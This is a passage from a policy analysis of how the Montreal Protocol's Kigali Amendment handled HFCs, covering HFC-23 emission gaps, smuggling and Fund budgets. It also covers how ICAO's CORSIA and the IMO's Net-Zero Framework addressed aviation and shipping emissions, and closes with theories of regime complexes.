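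The world total has fallen for only one year so far. Part of the earlier rise may reflect more countries reporting, since countries start reporting HFC data to the Secretariat when they ratify.

### European and American law

The EU began regulating HFCs in 2006 and tightened its rules in 2014, two years before Kigali. By 2024 it had cut consumption by 72 per cent, and it plans to reach 88 per cent by 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Kigali Amendment required a 40 per cent cut in 2024 and will not require 85 per cent until 2036. The EU and the treaty use slightly different baselines, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

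A 2024 EU regulation went further still, requiring HFC consumption to end by 2050. Everitt (2026) reported in *European HFC phase-out remains on track*, on the trade website Cooling Post, that companies legally sold 2 per cent less HFCs in 2025 than the EU maximum. European companies have therefore been responding to European limits and would probably have made most of these cuts without the amendment.

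The American case is less clear. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the amendment. The act requires the EPA to issue fewer and fewer allowances for making and importing HFCs, falling to 15 per cent of the baseline in 2036. The Senate approved ratification in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, but the act already required American companies to make the cuts regardless of that vote.

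Congress took the percentages and dates for the American HFC cuts largely from the Kigali Amendment. Without it, Congress might have passed a weaker law or none, so some of the credit for those cuts should go to the amendment.

In 2023, the EPA also restricted the use of more potent HFCs in new equipment. In September 2025, under the Trump administration, it proposed to relax some of these rules, including those for supermarkets and cold stores. The proposal did not change the allowances, which Congress had fixed by law. If companies are allowed to use HFCs in more new equipment while the total supply keeps shrinking, the main result will probably be higher HFC prices.

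### Cheaper substitutes and generous baselines

Some companies would have given up HFCs even without limits on them. Makers of household refrigerators mostly use isobutane, and propane is well established in small shop refrigerators. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Protocol's technical experts attribute the move away from HFCs in foams to regulation and the shrinking supply of HFCs. Many developing countries still use HFC-245fa to make foam because the newer products cost more. Medical inhalers have been slower to change because drug regulators must approve a new propellant. The first inhaler with a low-warming HFO has gone on sale in Britain.

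Cheaper substitutes therefore explain only some of the change. They are also partly a result of regulation, because manufacturers expanded HFO production to meet demand that governments had helped create.

The limits have probably had little effect in developing countries so far, because the baselines are generous enough for many countries to comply without cutting their HFC use. The amendment has mainly led governments there to set up import licences and quotas and draft plans. At the November meeting in Kigali, UNEP's deputy head, Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, said that the Multilateral Fund's investments had helped avoid more than 78 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, allAfrica reported. That is about a tenth of the HFC emissions that Velders and colleagues estimated for 2019.

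### Measuring HFC-23

The amendment's rule on HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, should have had a faster effect. It has no baseline or gradual timetable, and by the end of 2023 it had bound every country that reported making HCFC-22 for over a year. HFC-23 accounted for 15 per cent of the heat trapped by all HFCs in 2019, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). NOAA's estimate of the warming that Kigali will avoid excludes HFC-23.

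*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) compares countries' reports with measurements of the air. HFC-23 stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries, so a rise in its concentration almost directly measures new emissions. In 2023, stations far from any factory recorded a rise of 0.97 parts per trillion, to 36.8. Scientists used a model that divides the atmosphere into twelve boxes to calculate that this rise took 14,200 ± 700 tonnes of emissions. A satellite instrument has measured nearly the same rate of increase since 2012.

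At the treaty's GWP of 14,800, the measured HFC-23 emissions equal about 210 million tonnes of CO2. Government reports implied emissions of only about 2,000 tonnes, roughly a seventh of the measured amount.

Regional estimates come from stations closer to the factories. When the wind blows from eastern China to the Gosan station on Jeju Island in South Korea, for instance, the concentration rises, and scientists use weather models to work back to the emissions. Montzka and colleagues collected these estimates for 2023:

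| Area | From air measurements (thousand tonnes) | Reported by governments (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 14.2 ± 0.7 | about 2 |
| Eastern China | 5.6 ± 0.7 | 0.9 (all of China) |
| South Korea | 0.23 ± 0.02 | less than 0.01 |
| North-western Europe | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 0.02 (2022) |
| Western Japan | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.01 or less (all of Japan) |
| Australia | 0.025 | 0.055 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40 per cent of the difference between measured and reported emissions, with a plausible range of 30 to 50 per cent. A separate study, using a station in Guangzhou, estimated the region's emissions at 6.7 ± 3.1 thousand tonnes a year in 2021–2022, which is consistent with the Gosan figures but much less precise. Measured emissions in Europe and Korea are also several times higher than reported emissions, though the amounts are small.

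### Where the missing HFC-23 could come from

Between 1995 and 2014, the global measurements and the reports agreed to within about 1,000 tonnes a year. The gap then grew to about 15,000 tonnes a year within five years. During the same period, a few developing countries reported destroying, or using as feedstock, over 15,000 tonnes a year more than before. Emissions should have dropped sharply, but they rose to a record 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018–2019.

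Factories may well have destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported, though they must have destroyed some. By weight, HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were 1.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, about half of what they would have been if factories had released everything. Based on the reports, the figure should have been between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent. The Multilateral Fund interprets the treaty's phrase "to the extent practicable" as requiring 0.1 per cent in the projects it pays for.

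The other possibility is a source that nobody has identified or that experts have badly underestimated. The Protocol's technical panel added up emissions from the sources it knew of, including semiconductor factories, fire extinguishers and the manufacture of other fluorinated chemicals, and got only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year. Scientists had also wondered whether other gases turn into HFC-23 in the air. In 2025 two laboratory teams tested this by breaking down the main intermediate chemical with ultraviolet light, and found that only 0.17 per cent became HFC-23. The reaction can therefore produce at most about 220 tonnes a year, half the previous upper limit.

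More than half of the emissions also have no known location. The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, which leaves about 8,000 tonnes unaccounted for. Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States have no recent regional estimates, but together they reported only about 1,700 tonnes, or 7 per cent, of all the HFC-23 that factories generated in 2023. Even if those countries had released all of it, most of the 8,000 tonnes would still be unaccounted for. The rest could come from parts of China that the Gosan station does not cover, from factories that generate more than they report, or from unknown sources. The evidence doesn't yet show whether faulty reports or unknown sources are responsible, and Montzka and colleagues do not choose between them.

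The trend is more encouraging. Global emissions in 2023 were 16 per cent below the 2018–2019 peak, with an uncertainty of 6 percentage points, even though HCFC-22 production had grown by 15 per cent since 2019. Eastern China accounts for most of the fall. Its emissions fell from 8.0 thousand tonnes in 2019 to 6.0 thousand in 2020 and 4.6 thousand in 2021, then rose to 5.6 thousand in 2023. The scientists' report gives the uncertainty in the 2019 figure as 0.4 thousand tonnes in one part and 1.1 thousand in another.

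The Kigali rule may have helped, but the largest yearly drop came before China ratified the amendment in mid-2021. Chinese factories had already promised to control HFC-23 in return for money from the Multilateral Fund, so that promise may explain more of the drop.

### Smuggling

Smuggled gas makes national figures less reliable. Where quotas raise the price of HFCs, traders have a reason to smuggle them, and disposable cylinders make it easier. EIA's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* (2026) describes other weaknesses that governments discussed in 2025. Many HFC blends have no customs code of their own, some traders sell counterfeit products, and companies can sell their import quotas without the authorities publishing who bought them.

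Under a voluntary system, an exporting country can ask the importing country to confirm that a shipment is legal before it leaves. Several governments wanted to make this check formal or compulsory, because exporting countries can ignore an informal one. In 2025 governments also said they needed better information about illegal flows, including online sales, so any estimate of the world's illegal HFC trade is likely to be rough.

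Smuggling probably doesn't explain the 2023 peak. HFCs that are made legally and later smuggled across a border still count as production, and reported production fell along with consumption. Illegal production would be a more serious problem for the data because neither total would include it.

### Gas already in equipment

Even if the reported peak is real, emissions can keep rising for years as old equipment leaks. Purohit and colleagues, cited by the Ozone Secretariat, estimate that refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps caused 91 per cent of HFC emissions in 2020. EIA estimates that all old stocks, including CFCs and HCFCs, release 1.5 gigatonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. The stocks are still growing, and IGSD expects fluorinated gases equivalent to another 61 gigatonnes of CO2 to enter the market.

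Someone has to pay for collecting the gas before it leaks. Verra, which certifies carbon credits, recently approved a method for earning credits by destroying HFCs. The Protocol's experts on fire protection worry that this will make destroying old gas more profitable than recycling it, leaving less gas for uses that still have no good substitute. EIA also objects that companies can still legally make HFCs, so paying them to destroy the gas could repeat the mistake of the old HFC-23 credits. That risk is probably smaller if the credits cover only gas from scrapped equipment, but somebody would have to check where each cylinder came from.

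### The $695 million budget

In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Protocol's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported, so the budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it.

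The $695 million already includes the leftover money, so that money does not explain the shortfall. But it helped donors argue that the panel's estimates were too high. At the July meeting, Australia and the United States said that the previous budget, of almost $1 billion, had far exceeded what developing countries needed. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the panel to start from countries' actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allowed. The panel replied that it had been instructed to use the baselines. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it also admitted that it had been optimistic in assuming that all 19 developing countries then outside the amendment would join.

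Developing countries, including China, Indonesia and Türkiye, wanted a budget that matched the panel's estimate. EIA considered even that too low, partly because it left out the cost of collecting and destroying old refrigerants. The panel's first version, from May, had these parts:

| Purpose | Low estimate (million dollars) | High estimate (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the use of HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
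| Reducing HFCs | 702 | 1,053 |
| Ozone offices and running costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

The agreed budget would not quite cover the low estimate of the funding needed for HFCs alone. That estimate assumed that all second-stage HFC plans would be postponed until after 2029 and that India's group would get nothing before 2030. The high estimate assumed that 60 per cent of the countries with a first-stage plan would start a second, and that 60 per cent of India's group would get funding for their first.

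The donors had a reasonable point about consumption. If a country already uses less than its 2029 limit, the Fund doesn't need to pay it to meet that limit. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because the Fund's Executive Committee agreed on its rules for HFC costs only in December 2024, a year into the previous budget period, so some projects probably started late. The Secretariat calls the new budget adequate, which may be true if countries do only what the treaty requires by 2029, but the budget leaves much less for countries that want to move faster.

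### Limits that have not yet started

India and the other countries on its timetable have no HFC limit until 2028, and the Secretariat cannot calculate their baselines until 2027. Oman submitted a plan to limit its HFC use before the freeze, but the Executive Committee has twice put off a decision, according to EIA.

Most other developing countries face their first cut in 2029. Their baselines are so generous that good compliance that year would be only weak evidence that the amendment is working. EIA expects the next cut, to 30 per cent below the baseline in 2035, to be much harder.

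Better emission figures may come sooner. The full version of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year, will include new data on HFC trends. Finding the missing HFC-23 will probably take longer. The three monitoring stations that the Multilateral Fund has agreed to pay for should open in late 2030 or 2031, and an EU grant may add two or three more. Even then, Russia and much of Africa and South America would have no station close enough to measure their emissions.

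## What happened when aviation and shipping emissions were left to the UN agencies for those industries?

Under Article 2.2 of the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* (1997), developed countries "shall pursue limitation or reduction" of greenhouse gases from fuel used in international aviation and shipping, working through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). The article does not specify an amount or a deadline.

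Both agencies are older than the climate regime. ICAO, in Montreal, writes technical rules for airlines and airports under the 1944 Chicago Convention. The IMO, in London, writes rules on ship safety and pollution from ships.

Climate negotiators turned to these agencies because they could not agree which countries were responsible for the emissions. A ship may belong to a Greek company, fly the Liberian flag, buy its fuel in Singapore and carry Chinese goods to Brazil. In 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat listed eight ways to divide the emissions among countries, but each would clearly have left some countries worse off. Assigning emissions to the country where ships buy fuel would have given Singapore a very large total, and ships could have avoided a country's strict rules by refuelling elsewhere. Governments chose none of the eight. They still report these emissions separately, outside the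 national totals to which Kyoto's targets applied.

*Multilateral climate efforts beyond UNFCCC*, a 2011 paper from the American think tank C2ES, calls this arrangement delegation. Unlike the ozone parties at Kigali, the Kyoto parties set no limits of their own for these emissions. They also had no power over ICAO or the IMO, whose members include nearly every state, and no remedy if the agencies did nothing. The Paris Agreement doesn't mention aviation or shipping.

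### Equal treatment and lighter duties

The climate regime expects more of developed countries than of developing ones, a principle called common but differentiated responsibilities. *Climate Change and Reduction of Emissions of Greenhouse Gases from Ships* (Karim and Alam, 2010) points out that Article 2.2 follows this principle by placing a duty only on certain developed countries, but that the IMO has traditionally applied the same rules to all ships. ICAO's founding treaty also forbids discrimination between countries' airlines.

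The agencies had a practical reason for treating all countries' ships and airlines alike. Most of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage sails under the flags of developing countries such as Panama and Liberia, often for owners in Europe, Japan or China. If a rule covered only ships registered in developed countries, owners could escape it by registering their ships elsewhere. Airlines cannot change nationality as easily, but airlines from different countries compete on the same routes, and a charge on only some of them would move passengers to the others.

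China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia replied that equal rules would cancel a concession they had won in the climate talks. Article 2.2 partly supported them, since it says which countries have to act, but it does not require the agencies to exempt everyone else. The two principles also conflict less than they seemed to. Governments can apply one rule to all ships and use the revenue to help poorer countries, or treat all airlines equally on each route while leaving out routes to poorer countries. They tried both, but only after many years. By 2009 neither agency had agreed on any binding measure to control these emissions, according to *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), a report by the Brussels campaign group Transport & Environment.

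### How European pressure led to an aviation scheme

The EU lost patience first, and in 2008 it decided to bring aviation into its Emissions Trading System (ETS). The ETS requires companies to hand over an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and the number of allowances shrinks every year. From 2012 the law was to cover every flight into or out of Europe, including those of foreign airlines.

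China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to take part. In late 2012 the EU "stopped the clock" by limiting the system to flights within Europe, which gave ICAO time to find a global solution. In October 2016, nine days before the Kigali deal, ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). *CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026), a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports the scheme, partly credits the EU's plan for CORSIA's existence. That seems right, given how little ICAO had done in the previous decade.

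Under CORSIA, airlines can emit any amount, but if the industry's emissions exceed a baseline, they must buy credits for the excess from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, such as more efficient cooking stoves or protected forests. The original baseline was the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, which would have lowered that average sharply and made airlines owe far more, so ICAO's governing council switched to 2019 alone for the first three years. In 2022, ICAO's members set the baseline at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions from 2024 onwards. *Fact sheet CORSIA*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, calls this much more ambitious than the original plan. The new baseline is stricter than anyone expected in 2016, but looser than the average governments had agreed on would have been.

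### Working out what an airline owes

CORSIA counts only flights between two participating states. GreenAir News, a trade publication, gives the figures for 2024, the first year in which airlines owed anything. Emissions on the covered routes were 361,159,641 tonnes of CO2, and the baseline for the same routes was 305,522,071 tonnes. ICAO divides the excess by the year's emissions to get the sector's growth factor:

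(361,159,641 − 305,522,071) ÷ 361,159,641 = 0.15405257

Each government then multiplies its airlines' emissions on covered routes by this factor. Suppose an airline emitted 1 million tonnes on those routes in 2024:

1,000,000 × 0.15405257 = 154,053 tonnes to offset

If the airline also used approved low-carbon fuel that saved 4,000 tonnes, it subtracts them and must offset 150,053 tonnes. It repeats the calculation for 2025 and 2026, adds the three years together, and must buy and cancel one credit for each tonne by 31 January 2028.

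An airline's own growth does not affect this calculation. A European carrier whose emissions have fallen since 2019 must offset the same 15.4 per cent of its emissions as a Gulf carrier that has doubled in size. This favours airlines in fast-growing markets, many of them in developing countries, so it is a hidden form of the lighter duties that equal treatment was supposed to rule out. It also means an airline that cuts its emissions by a tonne saves only the price of about a seventh of a credit. From 2033 an airline's own growth will count for 15 per cent of the calculation.

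Credits cost about $10 to $22 each, according to *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026), a paper for the German research institute SWP. The airline in the example would pay between $1.5 million and $3.4 million for its 2024 emissions. If all its flights had been within Europe, it would have needed an allowance for every tonne. Brazzola gives a price of €66 to €93 per allowance, so a million allowances would cost €66 million to €93 million.

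### Participation and credits

CORSIA has three phases. Joining was voluntary in the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, and in the first phase, from 2024 to 2026. Airlines owed nothing for the pilot phase because traffic had not recovered. The second phase, from 2027 to 2035, includes states with a large share of 2018 air traffic whether or not they volunteer. It exempts the least developed, small island and landlocked developing countries unless they choose to join. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) counts 134 participants from 2027, up from 88 in 2021.

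Brazzola estimates that CORSIA has so far covered only about 60 per cent of international aviation emissions, because China, India, Brazil and Russia stayed out. In *Growing commitment to CORSIA*, IATA expects coverage of at least 85 per cent from 2027, but only if the largest states apply the rules. GreenAir News notes that ICAO cannot force them to. ICAO standards let a government opt out by notifying the agency that its own practice differs. In 2025, Transport & Environment's *Can this ICAO Assembly deliver on its promises for green aviation?* found that China, India, Brazil, Russia and the United States had not yet put CORSIA into national law.

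Airlines may also struggle to find enough credits. In October 2026, IATA expected them to need 169.5 to 214.8 million for the first phase, while sellers had only about 43 million ready, according to figures republished in *CORSIA* (Thome, 2026). ICAO's forecast of demand is lower, at 100 to 150 million, but still far above the supply.

Before a project can sell credits to airlines, its host government must promise not to count the same reductions towards its own climate target. The paperwork this requires is the main obstacle to the supply of credits. Barata and colleagues report that only fourteen countries had arrangements in place for authorising and tracking such sales. If ICAO relaxed this condition, the shortage would end quickly, but the airline and the host country could then both claim the same tonne of reductions.

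Even a credit that only one party claims may not represent a full tonne. Cooking-stove projects earn credits by reducing the wood that households burn, and the calculation depends on how much of that wood would have grown back anyway. A developer who assumes too little regrowth gets too many credits. ICAO has tightened its rules on this calculation for stove projects certified by Gold Standard, one of the programmes it accepts. Overestimating stove savings is a more ordinary weakness than that of the old HFC-23 credits, which gave factories a reason to produce more waste gas, but both arise because the seller and the buyer benefit from a generous estimate.

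### The EU's verdict in 2026

EU law required the European Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026. According to *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the Commission had to propose extending the ETS to flights leaving Europe if ICAO had not strengthened the scheme enough, or if participating states accounted for 70 per cent or less of international aviation emissions. On 17 July the Commission found that CORSIA had failed both tests.

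The European Commission's proposal was much narrower than the 2008 law. From 2029 the ETS would cover flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Europe's geographical centre, in practice Frankfurt. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) provides for another assessment in 2032, after which the EU could narrow the system to flights within Europe and to a few neighbouring countries, or extend it to all departures.

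The 5,000-kilometre circle includes Istanbul and Dubai, whose airports compete with European ones for connecting passengers, but not the United States, China, India or Brazil. The Commission had considered covering all departing flights but met opposition, according to *UN rejects EU carbon pricing for flights to Middle East* (Lecca, 2026). Transport & Environment's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* accepts the limit as a pragmatic first step that avoids retaliation, and calculates that the ETS would then cover about 59 per cent of emissions from flights leaving European airports. Until China joins CORSIA in practice, airlines will not pay for emissions from a flight from Frankfurt to Beijing under either scheme.

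ICAO objected that the proposal would undermine the only global measure and could charge airlines twice. The objection about double charging is weak because of the deduction. The objection about the global measure is more serious, since governments that agreed to CORSIA partly to stop European charges may see less reason to apply it. But those charges also got ICAO to act. The proposal still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, some of which defended the present division in a paper circulated by the Council of the EU (2026).

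### Shipping rules from 2011 to 2023

The IMO adopted binding rules earlier than ICAO. In July 2011 it amended Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to limit the CO2 that new ships could emit per tonne of cargo capacity and nautical mile. The limit required most new ships to be 10 per cent more efficient than older ones from 2015, 20 per cent from 2020 and 30 per cent from 2025. Existing ships needed only an energy-management plan, with no target.

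The IMO's rules applied to ships of every flag, and China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that voted against them. To soften the opposition, the majority added a duty to help developing countries with technology and let any government postpone the standard for its new ships by up to four years. Because the delay was open to every government, the IMO could offer it without formally giving up equal treatment.

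In 2018 the IMO adopted a strategy to at least halve total shipping emissions by 2050, compared with 2008. In 2023 it raised the target to net zero by or around 2050, with checkpoints for cuts of at least 20 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2040. Neither strategy binds governments or shipowners. Ships can meet the efficiency standard with better hulls and engines while still burning oil, so the IMO needed another rule to get owners to pay for cleaner fuel.

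### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO approved a draft of that rule, the Net-Zero Framework, in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. It would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce about 85 per cent of international shipping's CO2. It would limit greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, counting emissions from making the fuel as well as burning it. Each year would have a basic target and a stricter one, which in 2028 would be 4 and 17 per cent below the 2008 average.

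A ship that misses a target pays by buying "remedial units". For 2028 to 2030, emissions above the basic target would cost $380 a tonne, and emissions between the two targets $100 a tonne. Take a ship whose fuel is no cleaner than the 2008 average. For every 100 tonnes it emits in 2028, it pays the higher price on 4 tonnes and the lower price on 13:

(4 × $380) + (13 × $100) = $2,820

This is about $28 for each tonne the ship emits, compared with roughly $1.50 to $3.40 for an airline under CORSIA in 2024. The money would go into a fund to reward very clean fuels and help developing countries. Ships that beat the stricter target could sell their surplus to others.

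Pacific island states thought even this too weak. They had wanted a flat charge on every tonne of emissions, which would have raised more money and given every ship a reason to cut them. The two-target system was a compromise with governments, including China and Brazil, that opposed a general levy.

### Tacit acceptance

MARPOL's annexes normally change by tacit acceptance, so the IMO does not have to wait for governments to ratify a rule like this. Parties to the annex adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and governments then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it enters into force six months after the objection period ends for every party that did not object.

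Governments adopted the tacit acceptance procedure in the 1970s because earlier amendments to shipping treaties had waited years without getting enough ratifications to take effect. Under this procedure, a government that does nothing is bound by a MARPOL amendment, whereas the Kigali Amendment binds only governments that ratify it. The closest equivalent in the ozone treaties is an adjustment, which can only change the controls on substances already listed.

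A single government can still object and stay outside the new rule, but its shipowners gain little. MARPOL forbids parties from treating outsiders' ships more favourably than their own, so inspectors in participating countries' ports would apply the rule to those ships anyway. This probably explains why the United States tried to stop the framework before adoption, since a later objection would not have protected American ships in Rotterdam or Shanghai.

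### The adjournment in October 2025

The American delegation walked out of the April talks. Before the adoption meeting in October, the Trump administration threatened visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials against governments that supported the framework, and President Trump called it a "global green new scam tax". The United States also wanted the amendment to require express acceptance, which would have removed the advantage of the usual tacit acceptance procedure.

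Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Adjournment needed only a simple majority. Adoption would have needed two-thirds, and the countries that opposed the delay were well short of that. China, which had voted for the draft in April, supported the adjournment. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large fleets, abstained.

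American threats probably decided the result, because the rules had not changed between April and October. They cannot explain every vote, since Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had opposed the charge from the start. Tacit acceptance may even have made opponents fight harder at the meeting, because they would have had little chance to delay the rule afterwards.

### What the IMO decided in 2026

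In September 2026 the framework survived another round of talks largely intact, despite attempts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). It did less well in the last working group before the decisive meeting. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reported that several delegations there argued that mandatory payments fall entirely outside MARPOL Annex VI. This resembles the objection to HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, although a fuel charge is much more closely connected to air pollution from ships than HFCs are to ozone depletion.

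The IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and agreed on the outline of a new package, which will be the basis for another legal text, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. The committee neither adopted nor rejected the framework, and did not reconvene the adjourned session. Governments will negotiate again in April 2027.

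The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the two targets would become one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. The outline has no figures for the new targets. It also includes an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work". If companies choose the projects, they will probably prefer profitable ones, and small islands would get less than they would from a common fund.

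Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a result could have made it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines that ships and inspectors would need. His argument has some support, since the ozone parties also waited years for consensus on HFCs. But they ended up with a text that the main opponents accepted, whereas the United States is still proposing voluntary rewards instead of any charge. Tonga warned that the outline only postpones the main disputes.

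### What has happened to emissions

International aviation emitted 597 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, 12.6 per cent more than in 2023, according to ICAO figures quoted in Offset8 Capital's *CORSIA in 2025*. Much of the increase was recovery from the pandemic. The excess that airlines must offset for that year was 55.6 million tonnes, or about 9 per cent of the total.

Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) reports that IATA expects CORSIA to have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026. That is the amount airlines will have to offset by 2028, and most of the credits they need do not exist yet. None of it would come from aircraft emitting less. CORSIA has so far produced good data but hardly any measurable effect on the climate.

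Shipping has better figures, at least per unit of transport. Gao reports that its carbon intensity in 2025 was 33.1 per cent below the 2008 level. But if sea transport grows by half over the same period, a one-third fall in intensity leaves total emissions unchanged. The IMO's 2020 greenhouse gas study found that shipping's emissions, including domestic voyages, rose by almost 10 per cent between 2012 and 2018. It also found that more than half of the efficiency gains since 2008 came before 2012. The first IMO efficiency rules took effect only in 2013. High fuel prices and the slump after the financial crisis had already led owners to sail more slowly and buy larger ships. The IMO's rules deserve some credit for later gains, especially in the design of new ships, but they explain only part of the fall in intensity since 2008.

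Neither industry has begun to switch fuels on a large scale. Biofuels' share of reported marine fuel more than doubled in 2025, but only to 1.2 per cent.

### Agencies close to their industries

The agencies have abilities the climate regime lacks. For 2024, 128 states sent ICAO data covering 99 per cent of international aviation's CO2, according to *Airlines are about to receive their first carbon offsetting requirements*, an article in ICAO's online magazine, Uniting Aviation. ICAO also pairs experienced governments with others that need help, and 125 states have asked for this help. Governments already check ships' pollution certificates in port and can detain a ship that breaks the rules. A climate secretariat could not have built that inspection system in a few years, and its staff would have known much less about engines and fuel.

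Closeness to an industry also has drawbacks. The Chicago Convention requires ICAO to foster the development of air transport, so the agency that limits aviation's emissions must also help aviation grow. Offsets fit both aims, because airlines can expand as long as others cut their emissions. At the IMO, governments pay dues mainly according to the size of their fleets, and some have let private companies represent them. A company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, and its staff largely represented the country at the IMO until 2015, when the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went in person to ask for an emissions target. The country has since been among the strongest supporters of a charge on shipping emissions.

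But industry influence poorly explains the failure to adopt the Net-Zero Framework. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed that governments had not reached a deal and wanted one in force by 2029 if practicable (Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026)). Its members need to know which fuel their new ships should use. They also want a global rule to replace regional ones such as the EU's charge on ship emissions, which began in 2024. Airlines support CORSIA for a similar reason, and Brazzola notes that they became more eager to strengthen it when the EU was about to decide whether to extend its own system. In both industries, companies have backed a global rule most firmly when the alternative was a stricter European one.

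## When does extending an existing treaty to a new problem succeed?

The ozone parties never agreed on why they had authority over HFCs, yet they achieved much more than the UN agencies that the Kyoto Protocol named to deal with aviation and shipping emissions. A clear mandate therefore can't be the main reason an old treaty works for a new problem. Political scientists have several theories about when governments reuse treaties, and three other cases help to test them: geoengineering at sea, plastic waste, and the shipment of weapons of mass destruction.

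### Why governments start with the treaties they have

In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) argue that governments with a new problem consider four options in order: using the body that normally handles such problems, selecting a different existing body, changing a body's basic rules, and creating a new body. They think governments stop at the first option that is "good enough", because governments know too little to compare all four and choose the best. Many theories of cooperation assume that governments do make this comparison.

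HFCs fit this sequence well. Governments first used the climate regime. Some then turned to the ozone regime, but they had to change it rather than simply select it. They never negotiated a separate HFC treaty.

The theory explains the order better than the timing. In 2009 Micronesia thought the existing arrangement was inadequate. In 2013 China accepted talks on changing it, and India waited until 2014. Each government had its own standard for "good enough", and the theory gives no way to measure that standard in advance.

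The book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (2013), also claims that governments agree quickly if they cannot foresee who will gain and lose, but argue later when they have to revise the deal. At Kigali, governments had cost estimates for each proposal and a good idea of which companies would lose, so their years of bargaining are not surprising.

### When one treaty makes another problem worse

In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue that governments have a reason to join two regimes when progress on one problem makes the other worse. If progress on one also helps with the other, governments can enjoy the benefit without coordinating. Many scholars had previously assumed that governments join regimes whenever the two problems affect each other.

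The ozone treaty had both kinds of effect on the climate. Phasing out CFCs removed some very strong greenhouse gases, and governments left the two regimes separate. But the phase-out of CFCs and HCFCs also increased the use of HFCs, which governments eventually put under the ozone treaty. The theory, published four years before Kigali, gets both results right. It was not quite a blind prediction, because the article's references include a 2009 campaign paper on regulating HFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

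HFC-23 fits this pattern less well. The climate regime's carbon credits also did harm, by working against the HCFC phase-out, but suspending the credits was enough to stop it. Governments can sometimes remove such harm by repairing the treaty that causes it, which is much easier than extending the other one.

### Disputes between overlapping treaties

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources, a subject divided among treaties on farming, trade, patents and biodiversity. They expected governments to take a dispute to whichever body favoured them, and to spend much of their effort keeping the rules of different bodies consistent. They also expected negotiators to use vague language where rules conflicted, leaving officials to settle the conflicts later as they applied the rules.

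All of this happened with HFCs. India preferred to handle them under the climate regime, while the United States preferred the ozone regime. Negotiators wrote a special clause to preserve countries' climate commitments, and governments still disagree about the amount of HFC-23 that factories must destroy. But Raustiala and Victor would have expected much the same conflicts if the talks had failed, so their theory describes the dispute well without predicting who would win it.

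Robert Keohane and Victor were more optimistic in a 2011 article on climate change. They argued that governments' interests differed too much for a single comprehensive climate treaty, and that a loose set of institutions could adapt more easily to new information. Their view suggests that governments would take a manageable part of the climate problem to a body suited to it, as they did at Kigali. But the same reasoning would also have supported using ICAO and the IMO, so a loose system gives governments more places to try without making each attempt likely to work.

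### Ocean fertilisation under the London Protocol

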